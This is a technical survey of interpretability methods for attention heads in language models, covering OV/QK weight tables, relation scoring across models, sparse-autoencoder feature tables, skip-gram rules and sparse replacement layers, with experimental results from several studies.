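QK table:  W_U W_QK MLP₀(W_E)
```

A head that suppresses whatever it attends to should have very negative entries on the diagonal of its OV table. For 84.70% of tokens, the diagonal entry was among the ten most negative in its column. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of", "their" and "this". In real text, among pairs of tokens with an attention weight above 10%, the source was one of the ten most suppressed tokens in 78.24% of cases. Often the most suppressed token was closely related to the source, such as " prison" after attending to " prisons".

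The QK table has W_U on the left, where C_QK would have the destination token's embedding, so its rows are tokens that the model is about to predict. In 95.72% of rows, the largest entry was on the diagonal, which means that a stream predicting "love" attends most to "love". Since GPT-2 embeds and unembeds with the same matrix, the head might simply match similar vectors. To check this, McDougall and colleagues also put the effective embedding on the query side, and the diagonal then stood out much less.

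The pattern would be written as the skip trigram "love … (any token after which the model expects 'love') → less 'love'". The destination token is "and" in the example but could be almost any token. A table with ordinary destination tokens as its rows would not contain the condition that triggers the head.

To estimate how much of the head this mechanism explains, the researchers kept only the part of each source token's contribution that lowers that token's own logit. They kept this part only for the 5% of source tokens that the model predicted most strongly at that point, and replaced the other tokens' contributions with averages. They then measured the KL divergence from the original predictions and compared it with the divergence caused by replacing the head's whole direct effect with its average. The partial replacement caused 23.1% as much divergence as the full one, so the mechanism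 explains 76.9% of the effect.

The same procedure also recovers more than half of the effect of many other heads, although none scores as high as L10H7. L10H7's share falls to 45% when measured by absolute changes in loss instead of KL divergence. The test also takes the model's predictions and L10H7's attention weights from actual runs. When the researchers recomputed the attention using only the direction of each source token's unembedding vector, they recovered 25%. Including related tokens and fitting a scale and a constant for each token raised this to 61%. The OV table therefore describes this head much better than the QK table does.

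They also used one of the extra QK terms described above. When the model completes a sentence about Mary and John, earlier heads copy the right name to the end of the sentence. Multiplying those heads' OV matrices into the QK matrices of later heads showed that L10H7 attends more to a name when earlier heads have copied it, while some other heads attend less.

### Scoring heads against known relations

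Both of these studies concentrate on one model. Elhelo and Geva built a method called MAPS that reads the OV tables of every head in six: GPT-2 XL, Phi-2, two sizes of Pythia and two of Llama 3.1. It starts from lists of word pairs for 20 relations, such as country to capital, verb to past tense, word to first letter and English to Spanish. For a relation R with a list D of pairs (s, t), a head's score is

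```
φ_R = (number of pairs in D with t among the top k out tokens for s) / (number of pairs in D)
```

For copying, k is 1 or 3. For most other relations it is 10, or 25 in Llama 3.1, whose larger vocabulary has more tokens for the same word. In Pythia's tokenizer, 32 countries have a name and capital that are both single tokens. The best head in Pythia 12B scores 0.97 on these, so its table has the right capital in the top ten for 31 of them. A random ranking would put a given capital in the top ten with a probability of about 0.02%.

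Elhelo and Geva count a head as implementing a relation if it scores at least 15%. As a check, they replaced the heads with random matrices of matching mean and spread. No random matrix passed the threshold in five of the models. In GPT-2 XL, five did, compared with 250 of the 1,200 trained heads. The method can also detect suppression, using the lowest entries instead of the highest. In GPT-2 Small, it identified both of the previously known heads that suppress names, including L10H7.

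A table might still misrepresent what a head does, so they ran the models on prompts such as "This is a document about England" and checked whether each head's output at the last token promoted "London". When each head in Llama-3.1 8B could attend only to the word in question, the correlation across heads between this score and the score from the weights was 0.85 for capitals and 0.90 for antonyms. Because the attention is fixed, this version mostly tests the substitute for the embedding. With normal attention, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.86, but the correlation for a word's last letter fell from 0.67 to 0.36. Some drops were larger in the older models. For copying in GPT-2 XL, the correlation fell from 0.95 to 0.65.

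The scores come from single-token words but mostly carry over to words that the tokenizer splits. In 53 of 64 combinations of model, relation and type of attention, the correlation for split words was higher than for single-token words or at most 0.05 lower. This fits the idea that early layers gather a split word's meaning at its last token.

The strongest evidence comes from removing heads. Elhelo and Geva set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero at the last position of a prompt such as "The capital of France is". For comparison, they removed equally many random heads, and also tested the model on other relations with the high-scoring heads removed. These are some of the results for Pythia 12B:

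| Relation | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Relation heads removed | Random heads removed | Other relations, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89 → 0.90 |
| Country to language | 94 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.89 → 0.89 |
| Year to next year | 56 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 → 0.79 |
| Adjective to comparative | 150 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92 → 0.63 |
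| Copying | 150 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.88 |

The result for capitals is hard to explain unless the OV tables identify heads necessary for the task, but it does not mean that one head stores the capitals. Only 31 of the 75 heads passed the 15% threshold for this relation. The random heads could come from any layer, whereas the relation heads are mostly in the middle and upper layers, where removal may do more damage. The unchanged accuracy on other relations largely resolves this concern for capitals, but not for comparatives.

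Removing heads often had weaker effects in Llama 3.1. In the 70B model, accuracy on capitals fell from 0.84 to 0.29, but removing 133 heads only lowered accuracy on languages from 0.96 to 0.90, and accuracy on pronouns stayed at 0.98. Other heads or the MLP layers may be able to perform the same function as the removed heads.

Llama 3.1 also has groups of heads that share their key and value matrices, and Elhelo and Geva found that heads in a group often implement the same relations. This may be because the heads in a group compute identical value vectors, so their OV matrices differ only in W_O. If several of them attend to the same token, their combined effect is W_U times a weighted sum of their W_O matrices, times W_V X. Its rank is at most d_head, whereas heads with separate value matrices could reach a multiple of d_head.

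### Choosing which tokens to read

A list of relations finds only what someone thought to put on it. For an open search, plain top entries have the two problems described earlier: tokens with long embeddings get inflated scores, and a few source tokens can fill the whole list. MAPS therefore first ranks the source tokens by a salience ratio,

```
salience of token t = ‖W_OV x_t‖ / ‖x_t‖
```

where x_t is the token's embedding or its substitute. If one token has length 3 and the head turns it into a vector of length 6, its salience is 2. A token of length 1 that becomes a vector of length 4 has a salience of 4, although its entries in the table may be smaller. The second token is the better choice, because layer normalisation removes the difference in length before the head reads either one. The ratio ignores W_U, however, so a token can be salient because of output that only later layers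 use.

For each head, Elhelo and Geva take the 30 most salient source tokens and the top five out tokens for each, so no source token can account for more than five of the 150 entries. In GPT-2 XL, the average Jaccard similarity between the salient and plain selections is 0.01. At that similarity, two selections of 150 entries each would share about three. A reader's conclusions about a head can therefore depend heavily on how the entries were selected.

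They gave the salient entries to GPT-4o, a language model, and asked it to describe any pattern. It described one for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, and for 60–96% of those in the middle and upper layers. One head mapped a period of time to a longer one, such as "day" to "month" and "month" to "year". Human judges found that in 80% of cases GPT-4o was right about whether a pattern was present. The 30 tokens are a very small part of the vocabulary, so a correct description of them may still leave out most of what the head does.

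MAPS uses only the OV matrix, so it produces pairs such as "France → Paris" with no destination token. Two of its test prompts show why the destination is difficult to add. "The capital of France is" and "The official language of France is" both contain the source "France" and end with the destination "is", but the first should be followed by "Paris" and the second by "French". The skip trigrams "France … is → Paris" and "France … is → French" fit both prompts equally well. The prompts differ in the information that earlier layers have added to the residual stream from "capital" or "language", which a table with single tokens as its rows and columns doesn't include.

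## Replacing tokens with learned features

If one direction in the residual stream stood for "about to name a capital", researchers could give it its own row in the QK table, and "The capital of France is" would no longer use the same row as "The official language of France is". The usual tool for finding such directions is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rebuilds each residual vector x from a few parts:

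```
x = Σ_k f_k(x) d_k + e
```

Each d_k is a fixed direction, called a feature. Its activation f_k(x) is never negative, and most features have zero activation on any one input. The error e is whatever the network fails to rebuild. Training keeps both the error and the number of active features small. Because the features are learned rather than chosen in advance, people or other language models have to label them afterwards by looking at texts that activate them.

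### A table over pairs of features

Substituting this sum into the attention score between destination i and source j gives, apart from the terms that contain errors,

```
score_ij = Σ_q Σ_k f_q(x_i) f_k(x_j) (d_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K d_k)
```

The bracket is one entry of a feature-level QK table. If D is the matrix with one column per feature, the table is Dᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K D, and its rank is still at most d_head. A published SAE for GPT-2 Small has 24,576 features, which gives a table of 604 million entries, less than a quarter the size of the token table. The feature table's rows and columns can stand for features in any layer, including ones that no single token represents.

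The token tables are roughly a special case of tables over learned features. In a July 2025 note from Anthropic, Chris Olah treats token embeddings as very simple features of the early layers and unembedding directions as "say X" features of the late layers. A copying head maps the feature X to "say X", and a previous-token head maps X to "the previous token was X". C_OV is then one block of a larger table that covers all of the model's features.

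A feature entry is harder to interpret than a token entry. Exactly one entry in the token table applies to each pair of positions, whereas every pair of active features contributes an entry from the feature table, multiplied by both activations. An entry of 0.1 adds 0.1 to the score if both activations are 1, but 20 if they are 10 and 20. If 50 features are active at each position, 2,500 entries contribute. If each added or subtracted 0.1 at random, their total would typically be about 5 in either direction, which could outweigh a pair that contributes 4. A list of the largest entries therefore leaves out more for features than for tokens.

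The labels add a further source of error. *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams*, a LessWrong post, examines the QK and OV circuits of layer 13 in Google's Gemma 2 using a public SAE with about 16,000 features, which GPT-4o had already described. Anyone reading such a table has to trust that the SAE found meaningful directions and that GPT-4o described them correctly.

### Rules for the features of GPT-2's heads

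*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, by Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues at Princeton, applies the substitution to every head in GPT-2 Small. The researchers used the published SAE for the inputs and trained a new one, with 2,048 features, on the output of each of the 144 heads. They then asked which pairs of input features activate a given output feature, using two scores:

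```
attention score(q, k) = d_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K d_k
value score(k)        = uᵀ W_V d_k
```

Here u is the vector that the second SAE uses to detect the output feature. The SAE applies it to the head's 64-dimensional output before W_O, so neither W_O nor W_U appears. If both scores are high, the head implements what the paper calls a skip-gram rule, "k … q → u", which is a skip trigram with features in place of all three tokens.

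To find the rules for one output feature, the researchers took the 100 key features with the highest value scores. For each of these they took the 100 query features with the highest attention scores, which reduced 604 million possible pairs to 10,000. They ranked these pairs in two ways:

- The weight-based ranking multiplies the two scores, so it needs no text.
- The gradient-based ranking gives each pair's attention score a multiplier of 1, runs the model on a small sample of text, and measures how much the output feature's activation would change with a slight change in the multiplier.

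To test the rules, Friedman and colleagues sampled 100 features per head. A feature's list of rules predicts that it is active if any pair on the list matches, meaning that q is active at the current token and k is active there or earlier. The positive examples were the texts that activated the feature most strongly, and the negative ones were random texts that didn't activate it. (The paper's main text gives 100 examples of each kind and its appendix gives 150.)

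The paper concludes that around 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of features well. It presents precision (the share of predicted activations that are real) and recall (the share of real activations that the rules predict) only as curves. For a given number of rules, the gradient-based ranking has higher recall and lower precision. The text sample presumably helps its recall by favouring pairs that actually occur. Higher layers need more rules and still score lower, which the researchers think could be due to the SAE features.

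This test is fairly lenient. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, a rule that always predicts "active" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, which combine into an F1 score of 0.67, so a useful list has to score higher. A list that never predicts "active" is given a precision of 1, which can make short lists look better than they are. Random texts also rarely come close to matching a rule, as the researchers acknowledge, so the test seldom detects a rule that is too broad.

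These are some of the scores for two output features in the first layer, where input features correspond closely to tokens:

| Output feature is active at | Key feature | Value score | Query feature | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "then", after an earlier "If" | "If" | 0.139 | " then" | 0.132 |
| the same | "Both" | 0.108 | "én" | 0.076 |
| "com", at the end of a web address | "://" | 0.119 | "com" | 0.079 |
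| the same | "twitter" | −0.007 | "com" | 0.097 |

The first row explains most of what the first feature does. For example, the feature is active at the last word of "If that's his attitude, then". The second row looks like interference. A search of the weights can also return pairs that never occur. Two of the other top query features for "Both" appear to respond to text positions 69 and 81, but the sequences in this study are only 64 tokens long.

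Other features need many rules. One such feature is active in texts about cars, with " vehicle", " vehicles" and " truck" among its keys and " sober", " cruise" and " seat" among its queries. Its list of rules is longer but still easy to read, because any one match is enough and the rules don't affect each other.

### Absence and counting

The "twitter" row shows an absence rule. The feature is active at the end of "http://video.cnbc.com" but not at the end of "http://twitter.com". "twitter" has a higher attention score from "com" than "://" does, so it takes attention away from "://", which would otherwise activate the feature. The value score of "twitter" is also slightly negative. The feature therefore in effect represents web addresses without "twitter" in them. Someone who looked only at texts that activate the feature would probably label it "end of a web address" and miss the exception.

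The two attention scores differ by only 0.018, which would make almost no difference after the softmax if every activation were 1. If every activation were 20, the difference would be 7.2. The table alone therefore doesn't show that "twitter" suppresses the feature. To test for suppression in first-layer features with a distractor like "twitter", Friedman and colleagues took texts that matched the skip-gram rule and put one to four copies of the distractor in front. On average, the output feature's activation fell further with each copy.

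The paper's figures for how common distractors are seem to conflict. The figure is over a fourth of features for absence rules in the abstract, over a third of skip-gram features in the introduction, and most skip-gram features for distractors in the results section. The first two figures accompany statements about the first layer, and distractors become more common in higher layers, so the third may cover the whole model. The definition of a distractor also varies, starting from the key with the highest value score in the results section and from the pair with the highest product of scores in the appendix.

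None of these counts shows how often distractors matter, because the search can choose from about 24,574 other features to find one with a higher attention score and a negative value score. If only ten of them had a higher attention score and the signs of their value scores were random, at least one would have a negative value score 99.9% of the time. The share of matching texts that contain the distractor is a better guide, and it is 5 to 25%.

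Counting rules depend on how often a feature occurs. One output feature of head 10 in the first layer tends to be more active when "games" has appeared several times. This can happen when the first token of the text gets most of the attention and each copy of "games" gets a little of the rest. A head could also compare the counts of two features if their value scores are opposite, as in a known construction that checks whether brackets balance. The paper finds only a few examples of counting and does not estimate how common it is.

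All these rules assume that the same feature attracts attention and supplies the value. This fails for a head that detects whether the previous word is an adjective, because position determines where the head attends and the word's meaning determines what it writes. The rules also use only one feature at each position, so a rule such as "If … then" can't include a second pair of features that lowers the score when "If" is far away.

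### Explaining one attention score

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, apply the same algebra to one head and one pair of positions in a single prompt. They write the residual stream at each position as the sum of its active features, a constant and an error. Multiplying out gives one term for each pair of components, and these terms, which they call QK attributions, add up exactly to the attention score. They then sort the terms by size and read the largest.

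A QK attribution is a table entry multiplied by the two features' activations on a given prompt. A list of attributions therefore leaves out inactive pairs and shows how much each active pair contributed, which the global table can't show. But the list covers only one prompt, so it can leave out pairs that would dominate in another text.

To find out which heads are worth explaining, Kamath and colleagues also calculate each head's share of the influence of one feature on another. With a source feature v_s and a target feature v_t in the next layer, and activations a_s and a_t, a head's share is

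```
a_s a_t (v_tᵀ W_O W_V v_s) × attention weight
```

The bracket is an entry of a feature-level OV table, and the attention weight comes from the actual run.

Researchers applied this approach to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The heads responsible seem to attend both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the keys of these heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead. They had to change roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to get this result, probably because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending.

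In another example, a head uses several feature pairs at once. If the aunt is called "Mary Sue" and the second sentence ends in "Aunt Mary", a "Mary" feature in the query matches a "token after Mary" feature in the key, while features for names of aunts and uncles match each other. The cross terms between these two pairs are weak. A token table would capture all of this, if at all, in the single entry for "Mary" and "Sue".

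In questions such as "The color of a banana is yellow?", one set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another set does so when they don't. The researchers had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and then compare it with the colour in the question. When they replaced the query's "yellow" feature with a "red" one, attention shifted from the first set to the second and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

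The eigenvalues of W_QK support this account, since they are mostly positive for the heads that respond to a match and mostly negative for those that respond to a mismatch. They are computed from the weights alone, without features or prompts, so they are some evidence that the heads do the same thing beyond these examples. In general, though, Kamath and colleagues expect their labels for heads to hold only for the prompt they studied. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool for investigating attention heads, modelled on displays that show what activates a feature or neuron across a large body of text.

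QK attributions explain a score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of other positions. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the terms of those scores too, including the negative ones, but must search them by hand for important inhibitory effects. The SAE's error can also limit the analysis. In a multiple-choice question, they found that heads attend to the option with a "correct answer" feature, but they couldn't trace in detail how the model computes this feature because error terms obscured its inputs from other tokens.

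### Attempts at a shorter list of pairs

Each score has thousands of active pairs, so features that interact only in fixed pairs would help. Jermyn and colleagues tried to train such features directly. They learned separate features for a head's queries and keys, and allowed each query feature to interact only with the key feature of the same number, so only the diagonal of the resulting table can be nonzero.

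With one direction per feature, the researchers couldn't match the original attention patterns closely without too many features being active at once. About 1,000 features accounted for nearly all of the induction behavior, and adding more didn't help. The induction features were usually readable and often more specific than general token copying, such as one for surnames and another for syllables that start with C or K. They suspect that a reasonable number of single directions can't reproduce attention patterns, and they moved on to features with several dimensions.

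*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* also looks for low-dimensional subspaces of queries and keys instead of single directions. It finds such subspaces in large language models for categories of meaning and for binding, which links an item to the information that belongs with it.

Franco and colleagues do not use trained features. Each of their signals pairs an earlier component's output with one singular direction of the QK matrix. Together the signals account for the whole attention score, so there is no SAE error. The method refines one from Franco and Crovella (2025), *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*. Using a single run of the model, they find the signals that cause one head to attend to a token, then repeat the search on the heads that sent those signals until they have a circuit for the whole prompt.

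They applied the method to prompts about Mary, John and the drink. GPT-2 Small's circuits depend strongly on the order of the names, while Pythia-160M's are more sensitive to small changes in wording. Franco and colleagues found that the same components take part across four languages but often exchange different signals. A general table for a head would not show which of the head's directions each kind of prompt uses.

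However, singular directions can be hard to interpret. The researchers had a language model describe each signal, and counted the signal as interpretable if a judge model matched the description to the signal's strongest examples significantly more often than to random ones. This is a low standard, since a description only has to do better than chance, and 63% of signals met it in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The signals also scored somewhat below published results for SAE features, because singular directions aren't trained to be interpretable.

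### Splitting the weights themselves

SAEs split up the residual stream and leave the weights of the heads as they are. Bushnaq and colleagues, half of them at the AI company Goodfire, split the weights instead. Their rank-one pieces resemble those of an SVD, except that there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. For the query and key matrices of a whole layer, the split is

```
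W_Q = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ        W_K = Σ_k r_k s_kᵀ
```

In one head, query piece c and key piece k add (v_c · x_i)(u_c · r_k)(s_k · x_j) to the attention score, where the middle dot product uses only that head's coordinates. These middle dot products form a table with one entry for each pair of pieces, and the same pair can contribute to the scores of several heads.

The pieces, plus a remainder term, must add up to the original weights. Only a few pieces should matter on any one input, so training also removes combinations of the supposedly unimportant ones, chosen to damage the output as much as possible. It then adjusts the pieces so that these removals do little damage. This makes a piece less likely to seem unimportant only because another piece compensates for its absence.

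While studying how their four-layer model distinguishes sentences like "there is a problem" from ones like "it is raining", the researchers found a query piece in an attention layer that is active on some copula verbs, verbs like "is" that link a subject to a description. It interacts with two key pieces in particular. Paired with one, it detects "it" followed by such a verb. The other pairing has a largely overlapping role and a similar OV circuit. A token table might have large entries for "it" and "is", but it would not show that they belong to one mechanism spread over several heads.

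The pieces are parts of the model's own weights, so researchers can edit them directly. As a proof of concept, Bushnaq and colleagues rewrote part of how the model predicts emotions. They also report a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of active parts than with transcoders, which are SAE-like networks that reproduce what a layer computes. However, the method has to identify during training which pieces matter on each input, and mistakes in this step would distort the whole description. The evidence comes from one small model, so it doesn't show how well the method works on large ones.

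### Thousands of one-dimensional heads

Another option is to replace the attention layer. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a substitute layer, called Lorsa, to produce the same outputs as the original from the same inputs. Each Lorsa head has a one-dimensional value, so its OV matrix has rank one, and one list of sources and one list of outputs describe the matrix completely. Only the most active heads contribute at each position.

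| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Active Lorsa heads per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate sets of QK weights | 96 | 256 |
| QK dimension | 64 | 128 |

The QK side has no such simplification. When He and colleagues reduced the QK dimension, the results got much worse, so they kept it at its original size and made groups of 64 or 128 heads share the same query and key weights. Such a group is almost the same as one ordinary head that uses only a few coordinates of its value vector at a time. Requiring sparsity removes most of the freedom to mix these coordinates with an invertible matrix R, so single coordinates can become readable.

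One Lorsa head copies only "you" by induction, a function that two of Pythia's original heads share about equally. In Llama, on the prompt "36+62=", three heads identify the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to last digits from 4 to 6, and the third to last digits from 6 to 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. The conference version of *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* adds "subtoken induction heads", which work at the level of characters. These may be related to the pattern " Ralph … R → alph", in which the single token " Ralph" contains both the piece the head matches and the piece it copies.

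On automated tests of interpretability in Pythia, Lorsa heads scored higher than SAE features in 6 comparisons and lower in 3, with 15 ties. They are about as interpretable as SAE features, and they also show which source tokens each output came from. But most of the heads are inactive, and Lorsa's errors resemble those of SAEs trained on the same layer, so the two methods may be missing the same things. He et al. also failed to find Lorsa heads that work together across layers the way previous-token and induction heads do. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* has since combined Lorsa heads with transcoders for the MLP layers to produce graphs for the language model Qwen3-1.7B.

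### Building readable values into the model

All of these methods start from a model that was not designed to be interpretable. *Legible-by-Construction* (Oskin, 2026) changes the design instead. In its simplest version, a head passes each coordinate of its value vector through a sigmoid, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Each coordinate can then act as a feature detector, where 1 means the feature is present and 0 means it is absent. Extra terms in the training loss push the detectors to respond to few contexts and to stay close to 0 or 1.

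Because the sigmoid acts on each coordinate separately, it also prevents R from mixing them. In the first layer, the OV table becomes W_U W_O σ(W_V W_E), where σ is the sigmoid. The table's rank is still at most d_head, since the inner dimension hasn't changed. But the value of a sum of features is no longer the sum of their values, so the expansion into feature pairs no longer works on the OV side.

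Oskin trained five designs with 125 million parameters each. Between 44% and 62% of the value coordinates became selective detectors. In the deepest layers the share rose to 70–95%, and some detectors there responded to abstract concepts or to people and plurals. Accuracy on standard language tests was about the same as for an ordinary model, although the simplest design did worse on one measure of predicting the last word of a passage. He trained each model only once, so small differences could be due to chance.

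He had first tried to make the heads' outputs readable as tokens by tying what each head writes to the token embeddings. The values collapsed to constants because a head could lower the loss just by promoting common tokens regardless of context. In the designs that worked, W_O is unrestricted, so a reader can see what a head detects but has no equally simple way to read what it writes.
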